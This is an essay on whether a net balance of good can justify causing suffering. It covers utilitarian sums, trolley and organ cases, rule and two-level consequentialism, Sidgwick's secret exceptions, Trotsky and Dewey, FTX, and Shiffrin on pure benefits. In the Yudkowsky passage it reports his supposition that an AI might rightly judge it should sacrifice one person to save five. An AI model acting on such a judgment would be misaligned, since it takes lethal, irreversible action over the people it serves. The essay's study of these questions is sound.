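# Can a Positive Balance of Good Justify Creating Suffering?

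## What does it mean for a good end to justify suffering?

Moral philosophers disagree about whether a person may cause suffering to bring about a larger good, a question that comes up in medicine, war, punishment and public policy. People who answer yes often say that the end justifies the means. Most of the competing answers come from two families of theory. According to consequentialism, whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcomes are compared with those of the alternatives. According to deontology, some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the better outcome.

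### The base case

Suppose an act puts one person through 100 units of suffering and gives one unit of happiness to each of 1,000 other people. It affects nobody else. The total is

1,000 × 1 − 100 = +900.

This is a net-positive act: its benefits, added up over everyone affected, exceed its harms.

That sum assumes three things about well-being, meaning how well a person's life goes. The first is that suffering and happiness lie on one scale, so that a unit of happiness cancels a unit of suffering. The second is that a unit is the same size for the sufferer as for each of the thousand. The third is that amounts add across people, which philosophers call aggregation, so that 1,000 small pleasures count a thousand times as much as one, even though nobody feels more than one of them.

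Comparing the strength of different people's preferences is notoriously difficult. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry that we can learn which of two things Jones prefers by asking which Jones would choose when they conflict. But this test can't show whether Jones's preference is stronger than Smith's, because Jones and Smith may choose differently. Philosophers have proposed many solutions, and critics have attacked each.

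The base case avoids the problem by stipulating the units. That is harmless in a thought experiment, but less so for anyone who wants to defend a real act with a real sum. Still, the total can stay positive even if the stipulated units are somewhat wrong. If each unit of suffering really counts for *k* units of happiness, the total is 1,000 − 100*k*, which is positive as long as *k* is below 10.

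### What each theory does with the sum

Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that measures outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. Its classic defenders, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, took well-being to consist of pleasure and the absence of pain. Other utilitarians count satisfied preferences instead. On the classic view, an act is right only if its net total is greater than that of any other act available to the agent. An act with a total of +900 is therefore wrong if the agent could have produced +950 some other way.

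Sinnott-Armstrong warns that the common summary of utilitarianism, "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", is misleading. An act that gave one unit of happiness to each of 1,000 people and took 1,001 units from one other person would benefit nearly everybody, but a utilitarian would reject it because it would reduce total happiness by one unit.

Consequentialists need not be utilitarians. *do the ends justify the means?*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, shows the difference with five people whose lives go well to degrees 2, 1, 3, 1 and 98. One act would change these to 0, 0, 0, 0 and 942, and another to 100, 100, 100, 100 and 500. The totals are 942 and 900, so a utilitarian must choose the first act, which leaves four people at 0. A consequentialist who thinks a fair spread is part of what makes an outcome good can choose the second while still judging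 by outcomes alone.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007, revised 2024), the most familiar deontological theories forbid certain choices however good the consequences, even when one wrongful choice would prevent several others of the same sort. Philosophers call such a prohibition a constraint. McNaughton and Rawling's *Deontological ethics* (2011) defines constraints as moral restrictions that may require a person not to maximize the good, and that do not arise from special relationships such as parenthood. Some deontologists treat constraints as absolute, while others think a person may override them to avoid a catastrophe.

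The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, gave an example that shows how strong a constraint can be. A tyrant threatens to torture five people unless you torture one. If only the amount of torture mattered, you would have to torture the one. Foot pointed out that anybody could then make a wrong act your duty by threatening to do something worse.

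### Three stock cases

Much of the argument runs through three invented cases, in each of which one person dies and five live.

The switch case is adapted from Foot's article, in which the driver of a runaway tram will hit five workmen unless he steers onto a different track, where he will hit one. In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) gave the choice to a bystander. The trolley's brakes have failed and its driver has fainted, but the bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley away from five workmen and onto a side track, where it will kill one.

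In the footbridge case, the bystander has no switch and stands on a bridge over the track beside a man heavy enough to stop the trolley. Pushing him off the bridge would kill him and save the five.

In the organ case, a surgeon has five dying patients. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him to give up his organs, and he declines. The surgeon could cut him up anyway and save all five.

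Thomson reported that everybody she had asked thought the tram driver may turn, the surgeon may not operate, and the bystander may not push. She herself judged that the bystander at the switch may turn the trolley, just as the driver may. But as Peter Graham recounts in *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, she later decided that she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution, which implies that a bystander may not kill one person to save five.

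In these cases, the trade is between lives, each of the five stands to lose as much as the one, and the good achieved is preventing a harm. In the base case, the sufferer loses 100 units and no beneficiary gains more than one. These differences matter when reasoning between the two kinds of case, so a person could throw the switch without hesitation and still think the base case monstrous.

### A better outcome and a permissible act

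Asking whether +900 "justifies" the suffering can mean asking whether the act would make the world better or whether the agent may perform it. For a consequentialist, knowing which available outcome is best settles what to do. A deontologist can agree that five survivors are better than one, wish that the five had lived, and still hold that the surgeon must not kill the young man.

Thomson drew a similar distinction with a variant of the organ case. Suppose the five patients are dying because the surgeon poisoned them to inherit their money, and he now repents. If he does nothing, he will have murdered five people. If he operates, he will have killed one, wrongly but in an effort to save lives. Murdering five is worse than killing one, yet Thomson thought he plainly may not operate. She concluded that knowing which act is worse is not enough to settle what an agent may do.

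This separation allows two objections to the base case. One critic may reject the figure of 900 and deny that the outcome is better at all, perhaps because a thousand tiny pleasures cannot make up for one person's agony. Another may accept the figure but reply that nobody may treat a person that way to bring about the outcome. More happiness would not persuade this second critic, unless there was an enormous amount of it.

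The word "justify" also blurs the difference between what morality permits and what it requires. Thomson's respondents all said that the driver *may* turn the trolley, but only some said that he *must*. Thomson thought turning it was optional. She suggested that this is because the man on the side track did not volunteer his life, so whoever turns the trolley does him a wrong, although a permissible one.

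Utilitarians have little room for this middle ground. If the base case is the best act available, then on their view it is wrong to spare the one person. The agent has a choice only when acts tie for best. Deontologists usually think people may sometimes do less than the most good. A parent, for example, may save their own child when they could have saved two strangers. For deontologists, "a positive balance can justify suffering" may mean only that an agent who causes the suffering has done nothing forbidden.

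### The same total from different acts

The figure +900 does not show who got what, or how. It could describe a patient who goes through 100 units of pain in treatment and then enjoys 1,000 units of extra happiness. Here the same person suffers and benefits, and most people would consider the treatment worthwhile if the patient agrees to it. In the base case, all the gains go to other people.

The good could also consist of relief. If the act prevented one unit of pain in place of each unit of happiness, so that 1,000 people each avoided a mild headache, the balance would be the same. But someone who thinks relieving suffering is more urgent than making comfortable people happier will see a large difference between the two cases.

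Suffering is a means when the plan works through it, and a side effect when the plan would work equally well without it. It is a means if the thousand get their pleasure from watching the one person suffer, but a side effect if they get it from a new concert hall whose construction causes that person 100 units of misery. Thomson's test for whether an agent uses a person is whether the agent's plan would still have worked if that person had vanished just before it began. The concert hall plan would still have worked, but the spectacle would not. Foot had made the point with her tram driver, who would be delighted if the man on the track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, and would not then "leap off and brain him with a crowbar."

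Finally, the beneficiaries may not exist yet. Suppose the act creates 1,000 people whose lives each contain one more unit of happiness than of suffering, and one person whose life contains 100 more units of suffering than of happiness. The total is again +900, but if the agent had not acted, none of the thousand would have existed to miss out on anything.

### Where the maxim comes from

Paul's letter to the Romans, an early and influential text on the subject, opposes the maxim. Paul considers whether God is unfair to punish human wickedness if it serves to show his righteousness. At Romans 3:8 he says that his opponents attribute to him the conclusion "Let us do evil, that good may come". In the translations that Biblia's *Romans 3:8* collects, he calls this slander and says that those responsible deserve condemnation. The evil in question is sin in general and the good is honour to God,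 as TIPs' *Translation commentary on Romans 3:8* notes. Paul was therefore not weighing one person's pain against another's pleasure, but the principle he rejects is broad enough to cover that case.

People often credit Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine diplomat and political writer, with the maxim "the end justifies the means", but he never wrote it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Political misquotes* lists it among famous sayings that their supposed authors never said, and gives chapter 18 of *The Prince* as the nearest passage. There Machiavelli writes that in the actions of princes "one judges by the result", and that if a prince conquers and holds his state, people will always consider his means honest. He is describing how the public, of which he has a low opinion, judges princes.

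Machiavelli came closer to saying that the end justifies the means in *Founding a Republic*, a passage from his *Discourses*. There he defends Romulus, the legendary founder of Rome, who killed his brother and consented to the killing of his co-ruler. An 1882 English translation reads "when the act accuses him, the result should excuse him". Ninian Hill Thomson's translation, which Standard Ebooks publishes, instead has "the end may justify him", so its readers could reasonably think the maxim was Machiavelli's own. But his claim covers only founders and reformers of states who act for the public good. As evidence that Romulus did so, he notes that Romulus set up a senate at once and kept little power for himself. He also praised Cleomenes of Sparta, who had the city's magistrates killed to restore its old laws. He considered this project just, although the Macedonians defeated Cleomenes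 and it failed. Jean-Christophe Piot claimed in *Revealed*, a 2020 article for the French news site Mediapart, that Machiavelli did not believe the maxim. That is hard to reconcile with the *Discourses*, unless it means that he did not believe it of every end.

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the problem its best-known modern statement in *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture published in 1919. He distinguished an "ethic of responsibility", whose followers answer for the foreseeable results of their actions, from an "ethic of ultimate ends", whose followers act rightly and leave the results to God. A consistent follower of the second ethic must refuse all morally dangerous means, although its name sounds like permission to do anything for the sake of a goal. Weber complained that, in practice, such people often preach against violence and then call for one last violent deed to end all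 violence.

Weber did not think the ethic of responsibility solved the problem either. He argued that good ends often require "morally dubious means", and that no ethical system can show when, or how far, the end justifies them. His example was a group of revolutionary socialists who, during the First World War, preferred some more years of war followed by a revolution to an immediate peace without one. Weber expected that revolution to achieve very little, and thought that even a convinced socialist might reject a goal that required more years of war. A utilitarian can agree with him about the socialists and still reject his general claim, because utilitarianism does have a rule for when an end justifies its means, which is to add up the gains and losses and compare the totals.

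## Why do consequentialists say yes, and when do they still refuse?

### The direct argument

The usual consequentialist argument for a net-positive act has four steps. Suffering is bad and happiness is good, whoever experiences them. We can compare amounts of the two, and so rank whole outcomes from better to worse. Anyone who refuses the act with the best outcome therefore chooses a worse one. It is wrong to knowingly choose a worse outcome. In the base case, an agent who refuses leaves the world 900 units worse off than it could have been.

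Consequentialists judge doing nothing by its consequences, as they do any other option. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), defined the right action as the one with the best results among all those the agent could have performed by trying.

Critics who dispute the figure of 900 reject the second step, and deontologists who accept that figure but still forbid the act reject the fourth.

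A common reply to the claim that the end never justifies the means is that nothing else could. A means is something we do for the sake of something else. Cutting a person open has nothing to recommend it except the recovery it leads to, so if anything justifies the cut, the recovery does. This is right, but it doesn't refute deontology. Deontologists already accept that a harmful act needs a good end, but they deny that a good end is always enough. A surgeon, for example, also needs the patient's consent, which is not a result of the operation.

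The philosopher Peter Singer makes a more modest claim in *Practical Ethics*. Discussing people who broke the law for a cause, such as Oskar Schindler, who protected Jews from the Nazis, he calls "the end never justifies the means" a simplistic formula. Most people think lying is wrong, he says, yet they will lie to spare the feelings of a well-meaning relative who has given them an ugly present. If so small an end can justify a lie, a large one surely can, and the hard question is which ends justify which means. This argument refutes the "never" in the formula, but it does little to settle the base case, because someone who tells white lies can still think torture is different.

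Smart's own argument appealed to compassion. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), he imagined promising a friend dying on a desert island that he would give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. Nobody else knows about the promise, and once rescued, he could do more good by giving the money to a hospital. Returning to the example in 1973, he asked readers to think of the people dying of painful tumours whom the money could have saved, and said that anyone who insisted on the jockey club was open to the charge of heartlessness. Keeping any rule a deontologist lays down will, on some occasion, leave misery that somebody could have prevented.

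Smart thought that ultimate moral principles express attitudes, so he did not offer this as a proof. He could only appeal to an attitude he expected his readers to share, which he called generalized benevolence, the wish for good consequences for everybody. He also admitted that it was harder to argue against a "restrained deontology" that only adds principles of justice and fair distribution to the utilitarian one.

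### The sheriff and the innocent man

The philosopher H. J. McCloskey criticized utilitarianism on grounds of justice. He imagined a small-town sheriff whose only way to prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people is to frame and execute an innocent man. A utilitarian seems to have to tell the sheriff to do it.

Utilitarians usually answer that the fraud might come out, and that the damage to public confidence in the law would then be worse than the riots. For example, suppose the riots would kill 300 people and exposure would do as much harm as 10,000 deaths. Framing the man would cause one certain death, plus an expected harm of 10,000 deaths multiplied by the probability of exposure. The total is less than 300 only if that probability is below 2.99 percent, and few sheriffs could be so confident of keeping the fraud secret.

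McCloskey then changed the story so that the sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody will ever find out. The utilitarian's answer no longer works, and a critic can change the story in the same way to remove any other bad side effect the utilitarian brings up. In *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment* (1965), McCloskey concluded that utilitarianism, applied consistently, requires unjust punishments. He thought that the question of which punishment is just is more basic than which does the most good, and that we have to answer it first.

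Smart accepted the verdict. McCloskey had remarked that Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian he knew of who was "happy" to do so, and Smart objected to that word (Smart and Williams). He was unhappy with the verdict, but he also found the alternative unpalatable, since it means letting hundreds of people die painful deaths that one could have prevented. He hoped that the case would never become more than a logical possibility. A utilitarian can consistently hope this, because injustice causes misery and is at best the lesser of two evils.

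He added that we would probably dislike and fear a man who could bring himself to frame the prisoner, because such a man would be capable of terrible things when his own interests tempted him. A utilitarian might therefore prefer to be someone too squeamish to always do the right utilitarian act, and to live among people like that.

The case did shake Smart's confidence in his method. His policy was to use a general principle to correct our feelings about particular cases, since those feelings may come from childhood conditioning. He conceded that our approval of the principle may come from conditioning too, and that McCloskey's example gave him some sympathy for the opposite policy. He ended by suggesting that perhaps no ethical theory can fit all our attitudes. Readers who are more certain that the sheriff must not do it than they are of anything in the four-step argument have no reason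 here to change their minds.

### Two levels, and ideal rules

In his remark about squeamish people, Smart distinguishes which act is best from which habits are best. Most consequentialists rely on some version of this distinction when they refuse to cause suffering that seems to be outweighed by the good it would produce.

In act consequentialism, the simplest version, whether an act is right depends only on its results, and moral rules are only rules of thumb. Smart gave two main reasons for following them anyway, lack of time and bias. A man who sees someone drowning should jump in without calculating, even near Berchtesgaden in 1938, where the person in the water might be Hitler. An unhappily married man considering divorce will probably exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children, so he is likely to do better by following common morality than by calculating.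 Praise and blame also have consequences. Smart thought rescuing Hitler would have been wrong, but he would have praised the rescuer because the urge to save drowning people usually does good.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare developed these ideas into a theory with two levels of moral thinking. He set it out in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), and at greater length in his book *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that they learned growing up and feel guilty about breaking. At the critical level, they reason as act utilitarians, with all the facts they can get, to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. Hare placed real people somewhere between an imaginary "archangel", who has superhuman knowledge and no selfishness and needs only the critical level, and an imaginary "prole",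 who can manage only the intuitive one.

This gave Hare a different response to the sheriff case. Our horror at framing an innocent man comes from principles suited to the world we live in, where sheriffs cannot be certain that a riot will happen or that the frame-up will stay secret. That horror is weak evidence about what would be right if sheriffs could be certain. So Hare could agree that the archangel would frame the man and still want every actual sheriff to find it unthinkable.

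Rule consequentialists use consequences only to choose the rules, then judge acts by those rules. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), the philosopher Brad Hooker held that an act is wrong if it breaks the best code, which is the one that would have the best expected results if the great majority of people in each new generation accepted it, taking into account the burden of teaching it. A code that allowed surgeons to take organs from unwilling patients would save some lives, but people would know about it and avoid hospitals. The best code therefore forbids the operation, and a surgeon who operates acts wrongly even when operating would do more good than harm.

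Hooker's code also includes a duty to prevent disasters, which can override the other rules. His theory therefore gives a less clear answer about the sheriff than about the surgeon, because the answer depends on whether hundreds of deaths count as a disaster. McCloskey thought appealing to rules failed anyway, since an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one.

### Rule worship

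Smart agreed that a rule that it is best to keep in 99 percent of cases is an excellent rule of thumb for anybody who is hurried or biased. But suppose we have worked out the consequences, trust our own impartiality, and know that this is one of the other cases. Smart called it "superstitious rule-worship" to keep the rule then and cause misery we could have avoided.

Smart adapted Mill's comparison of moral rules to the nautical almanac, which sailors take to sea because they cannot stop to do the astronomy. He imagined an almanac that is right only 99 percent of the time, and sailors who can work out their exact position by a long calculation. It would be absurd for them to do the calculation, discover that the almanac was wrong, and still steer by it.

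Smart also doubted that rule utilitarianism could stay distinct from act utilitarianism. In Smart and Williams, he took up David Lyons's argument that if breaking a rule in certain circumstances has better results, a rule with an exception for those circumstances is better. After enough such exceptions, the rules recommend exactly what an act utilitarian would do. Smart suspected that the only rule that could cover every unforeseen situation was "maximize probable benefit".

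Hooker has a good answer to the argument about amendments. Ordinary people have to be able to learn his code and rely on each other to keep it, which would be impossible if it had thousands of exceptions. He answers the charge of rule worship by saying that he accepts rule consequentialism because he thinks it matches our moral convictions, and ties them together, better than its rivals do, and not because he starts from a commitment to maximizing the good. This makes him consistent, but he can no longer use Smart's appeal to compassion, because he too will sometimes tell people to keep a rule when breaking it would have prevented suffering. Bernard Williams, who wrote the critical half of Smart and Williams, thought that theories that rely too freely on indirect methods lose their utilitarian rationale.

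The charge applies less to Hare, since he valued the principles only for their effects. His difficulty is that the same person has to think at both levels. A sheriff might calmly conclude that framing the man is best, and know that his horror at the idea comes from a useful upbringing. Unless he doubts his calculation, he has little reason to heed the horror.

### Acts that are right only in secret

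If he does not doubt it, he should frame the man and keep quiet. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw this implication and accepted it. In *Methods of Ethics*, he first set aside a more ordinary kind of exception. A utilitarian may think it right to lie to someone who asks how he voted in a secret ballot. But if his reasons are good, they are good for everyone in his position, so he has only replaced a simple rule about lying with a more complicated one that he would be glad for everyone to follow.

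The troubling exceptions are acts that do good only because few people do them. An army marching across a bridge may break it, though a single traveller would not. In the same way, a society may need most people to keep a rule and yet be slightly better off if a few people break it. Sidgwick could not show that this reasoning was unsound, but he thought a conscientious person could very rarely use it, because they would have to be sure that their own breach would not weaken the rule.

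Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. He therefore thought that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly secret too, and that they might reasonably want most people to reject their theory if most people would calculate badly with it. Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because an enlightened few would live by one morality and manage everyone else with another.

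In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick and tested his view on a version of the organ case. A surgeon performing a delicate brain operation could let the patient die without anyone suspecting her, and the patient's organs would save four other people. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agreed that killing the patient would be right in these circumstances. They think it seems unacceptable because it is one of the rare acts that are right only if the agent can expect perfect secrecy, and that nobody should recommend to others.

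Hooker replied in *Publicity in morality* that such conclusions follow from the standard form of act consequentialism. Its supporters judge every act by its consequences, including acts of blaming, punishing and recommending. So it can be right to kill the patient, wrong to advise another surgeon to do it, and right to punish the surgeon who did. Hooker's own theory avoids this, because its rules are ones that nearly everyone accepts.

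A consequentialist who allows secret exceptions also becomes harder to believe. After a debate, the economist Bryan Caplan noticed that Singer, who had once argued that we must give all our surplus wealth to the poor, now proposed a rough target of 10 percent of income. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan called it "all but certain" that Singer was feigning moderation for the greater good. That is too strong. A utilitarian can openly recommend a low target because more people will meet it. Still, it is reasonable to have Caplan's suspicion about anyone who thinks it can be right to conceal what morality requires. The surgeon's patients would have the same reason to distrust her if she assured them that she would never do such a thing.

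### Being sure and being right

Secrecy also prevents other people from pointing out a mistake, and the possibility of a mistake gives consequentialists their best reason for refusing. Suppose an act costs 100 for certain. It also yields 500 if the agent's belief about it is true, and nothing if the belief is false. If *p* is the probability that the belief is true, the expected result is

500*p* − 100,

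which is zero when *p* is 0.2.

Suppose an act is certain to do 100 units of harm and will do 500 units of good if the agent is right about it. An agent who feels 90 percent sure will expect a net gain of 500 × 0.9 − 100 = 350. But if only one in ten of the agents who feel this sure about such acts is right, the expected result is 500 × 0.1 − 100 = −50. Out of a hundred of these agents, ten will produce a net gain of 400 each and ninety will produce a net loss of 100 each, for a total of −5,000. If all hundred obeyed a rule against the act, they would give up 4,000 in gains but avoid 9,000 in losses, and the total would be zero.

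When real exceptions to a rule are rare, even quite good judges can be right only one time in ten when they think they have found one. Suppose that breaking a certain rule is for the best in 10 cases out of 1,000. An agent recognizes 9 of those 10 and mistakes only 10 percent of the other 990 cases for exceptions, which makes 99 false alarms. The agent will then feel justified in breaking the rule 108 times and be right 9 times, or about one time in twelve.

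This is also the best answer to the charge of rule worship. Smart's sailors *know* that their calculation is right and the almanac is wrong. Smart allowed that if they were likely enough to miscalculate, they should stick to the almanac, even though it is sometimes wrong. He compared them to a utilitarian who follows a conventional rule because he suspects himself of bias. The remaining dispute is a factual one about how often people are right when they think they have found an exception.

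In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, suggested that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves. If so, the feeling that one's own rule would benefit everybody is poor evidence that it would. He proposed the rule "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe", and a similar rule against murder. His argument was consequentialist. People who reason that the end justifies the means tend to produce awful results, so a person who cares about results should not reason that way.

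Yudkowsky imagined using this to escape the footbridge case, by replying that no human can be as certain as the story requires. He thought this reply was a dodge, and that it is fair to ask us to consider such cases. He also refused to extend the rule to all possible agents. He thought it would not be alarming if an AI, in a society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates, judged it right to sacrifice one person to save five. Creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimated the harm their self-interested acts did to others, would need the rule that "the ends do not prohibit the means".

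His essay mentions historical statistics on how such reasoning turns out but does not give any. The evolutionary story is mainly about acts that benefit the agent, so it gives less reason to distrust someone who gains nothing. It also gives less reason for distrust when other people can check the reasoning, or when the same kind of act has been done often enough to measure its results, as with an established medical treatment.

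A further problem is that a low success rate is a reason to refuse modest gains but not enormous ones. If the act yields 50,000 when the belief is true, it breaks even at a probability of 0.002, and agents who are right only one time in ten can expect a gain of 4,900. A low success rate would be a reason to refuse enormous gains too if people who promise them are right much less often, and there is good reason to think that they are.

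### Trotsky, Dewey and the liberation of mankind

In the 1930s, the promised gain was often the liberation of mankind. Stalin's supporters defended his purges as necessary for socialism, and his critics blamed them on the belief that the end justifies the means. Stalin's courts had also accused the exiled revolutionary Leon Trotsky. A commission under the American philosopher John Dewey held hearings in Mexico in April 1937 on the charges and cleared him. Novack (1965) recounts that Trotsky then wrote *Their Morals and Ours*, that Dewey criticized it in August 1938 in the magazine that had published it, and that other work kept Trotsky from writing his planned reply.

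Trotsky argued that only the end can justify the means, and that the end must be justified too. For a Marxist, an end is justified if it leads to more human power over nature and to the abolition of one person's power over another. He denied that this permitted every means. In a passage that Workers Vanguard reprints, he rejected means that set one part of the working class against another, try to make the masses happy without their participation, or replace their faith in themselves with worship of leaders, because such means work against the liberation they are supposed to bring.

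Dewey (1938), in *On Their Morals and Ours*, also held that only consequences can justify a means. But he pointed out that "end" can mean either the actual outcome or the "end-in-view", the idea of an outcome that guides a person's actions. The two differ as a finished house differs from the builder's idea of it. He thought the maxim that the end justifies the means had earned its bad name because people treat the end-in-view as the justification. Because they are sincere about the goal, they never examine what their chosen means will actually cause.

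Dewey accused Trotsky of deducing his means, the class struggle, from a supposed law of history. Someone who took the liberation of mankind seriously as an end would examine every method that might achieve it, without deciding beforehand which to use, and judge each by its probable results. Dewey compared Trotsky to a biologist who claims to deduce the only way to health from one biological law, and so sees no need to study any more biology. Even if class struggle were the law of history, it would not follow that it leads to liberation, and the law would not settle which of the many ways of conducting the struggle to choose. Dewey did not rule out class struggle as a method, but he wanted Trotsky to defend it by its results.

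New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* also reads Dewey as objecting mainly to Trotsky's unexamined choice of class struggle, not to the idea that ends justify means. The two men agreed that anyone who appeals to an end must count what the means will cause. Trotsky's list of unacceptable means shows that he did some of this counting, but every item on it concerns damage to the workers and their movement. In the same essay he took responsibility for a 1919 decree against the relatives of Red Army officers who might betray the revolution. A full count would have to include what those relatives suffered, whether or not it harmed the revolution.

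Smart faced the same issue in Smart and Williams, where he wrote that causing misery and death to tens of millions of people would be right if we knew for a fact that it was the only way to save hundreds of millions from death and greater misery. He saw no difference in principle between this and a battalion commander sacrificing a patrol to save a company. He thought the tyrants were wrong about the facts, because they treated probabilities as certainties. Neither Bentham nor Marx, for example, could have foreseen the atom bomb. Atrocities also brutalize the people who order them and carry them out. Smart thought that anyone who sacrificed the present on a large scale for a future so hard to foresee must be mad.

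Smart's arithmetic alone would not have led him to refuse. If killing 10 million people would save 100 million, the gamble breaks even at a probability of only 0.1. His refusal therefore depends on the side effects and on how badly people predict the distant future, and it would lapse if the predictions became good enough. Deontologists who believe in constraints that hold even for someone who can calculate consequences perfectly object to his refusal being conditional in this way.

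### FTX

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, consequentialists had to explain in public why they would refuse to cause suffering for a greater good. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the main funders of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. A jury in New York convicted him of fraud a year later.

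On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stating in its title that fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable. His post linked to Yudkowsky's essay, as did others on the forum that week. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, wrote on Twitter that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning. He quoted his own earlier book, where he had written that naive calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it brings about the best outcome. The first claim is the argument from fallible judgement, which a utilitarian can accept, and the second is a deontological constraint.

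Bankman-Fried apparently accepted neither. Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm that had taken the customers' money, testified at his trial that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism did not work. He agreed with Smart about rule worship but, unlike Smart, did not distrust his own calculations.

The bankruptcy lawyers later recovered enough to repay most customers the value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy, partly because some of the company's investments had risen in price. The recovery made the outcome less bad, but it did not improve the decision. In Smart and Williams, Smart calls an act "right" if it in fact has the best results, and "rational" if it is likely to have them on the evidence available to the agent. Secretly gambling with other people's savings was irrational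 in this sense, however much of the money came back.

One exposed fraud is weak evidence about how often confident rule-breakers are wrong, since successful frauds tend to stay unknown. The public condemnations are also weak evidence of what effective altruists believe, because a follower of Sidgwick who privately approved of a well-hidden fraud would have had good reason to condemn this one just as loudly.

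## Does it matter whether the person who suffers is the one who benefits?

### Painful treatment of a child

A two-year-old with leukaemia faces years of needles, nausea and hospital stays. The child cannot consent and may fight every injection, but would die without the drugs. Almost everyone thinks that the doctors may treat the child and that parents who refused would be doing wrong. So most people accept that it can be right to make someone suffer without their agreement.

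Two features of the case could explain this. The child who suffers is also the one who gains, and the gain is an escape from something worse. A case can have one feature without the other. Suppose a surgeon takes bone marrow from a healthy child, who is too young to consent, to save her sister's life. The surgeon averts something worse, but for someone else. Or suppose a surgeon performs a painful operation on a healthy boy to give him perfect pitch. The boy who suffers also gains, but he was never in danger. Many people who have no doubts about the leukaemia treatment would hesitate to approve the marrow donation and would reject the perfect pitch operation. The base case, in which one person suffers 100 units so that a thousand others can gain one each, has neither feature.

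An adult's consent changes the question. A singer may choose a painful throat operation for the sake of her career without having to convince her surgeon that the career is worth the pain. When a patient cannot choose, someone else must, and the kind of benefit matters much more.

### The rescuer and the gold

The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin (1999), in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, argued that even when the person who suffers is the one who benefits, it matters whether the benefit spares them something worse. In one of her examples, a rescuer can save an unconscious accident victim from death only by breaking his arm. The rescuer may break it unless there is evidence that the victim would object. In another, the unconscious person is in no danger, but breaking his arm is a necessary part of giving him a superhuman memory or an extra twenty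 IQ points. Shiffrin thought this wrong, or at least much harder to justify. She called such goods pure benefits, meaning goods that do not consist in removing or preventing harm.

In her best-known example, a rich man called Wealthy wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off. He cannot visit or communicate with them, so he flies over and drops a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million, taking care not to hit anyone. One cube breaks the arm of an islander called Unlucky, who keeps the gold. Unlucky admits that he is better off overall, but he is not sure he would have agreed to the risk if Wealthy could have asked him. Shiffrin thought that Wealthy had wronged Unlucky and owed him an apology.

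Shiffrin concluded that, without a person's consent, we may inflict a lesser harm to save them from a greater one, but not merely to give them a pure benefit. She thought that pain, injury and disability are special because they force on a person conditions that clash with their will, which merely lacking a pure benefit does not do. Many philosophers instead put harms and benefits at the two ends of one scale. Suppose the injury is 100 units bad for Unlucky and the gold is 1,000 units good for him. Unlucky himself then has a balance of +900, but if Shiffrin is right, even that does not justify what Wealthy did. She also applied the principle to having children, who cannot consent to being born.

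Part of our unease about Wealthy may come from the danger. In 1999, $5 million worth of gold weighed more than half a tonne, and someone who drops anything that heavy near pedestrians is reckless however carefully he aims. To remove the danger from the example, we can imagine a cube that was certain to break Unlucky's arm and could do nothing worse. The case against Wealthy is then weaker, although he still seems to have had no right to break somebody else's arm.

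A critic can also explain both cases by what we can safely assume a stranger wants. Nearly everyone would rather have a broken arm than die, so the rescuer can presume consent. People differ much more about trading injuries for money. Suppose Unlucky had often told his friends that he would break an arm for a tenth of the sum. Dropping the gold on him would then seem much less bad, although the harm and the benefit would be the same. This suggests that the difference between pure benefits and prevented harms matters mainly as evidence of what people want. But this may not be the whole explanation, because most people probably would accept a broken arm for $5 million, and many of them would still expect Wealthy to apologize.

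Parenting raises another difficulty for Shiffrin's view. Parents make their children sit through school and practise the piano, often against the children's will, and this does not seem to wrong the children. Shiffrin could say that boredom is not a harm in her sense, or that a child who grows up without schooling suffers a harm, so that schooling prevents one. The second answer makes the line between preventing harm and giving a benefit depend on what we think a person ought to have. A critic will ask why growing up unable to read is a harm but growing up unable to play the piano is not.

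The principle is also hard to believe when the harm is tiny. It would be strange to forbid a pinprick that would give an unconscious patient decades of extra joy. Shiffrin's milder wording, that such acts are much harder to justify, could permit the pinprick. But if a large enough pure benefit can justify a small harm, then harms and benefits can be weighed against each other after all, with harms counting for more.

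### Separate lives

In the base case, somebody else gets the benefit. The best-known objection to such trades is that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons, which the American philosopher John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It makes sense for me to go to the dentist today to avoid worse toothache next year. Rawls thought that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society as though it were one person, and so do "not take seriously the distinction between persons".

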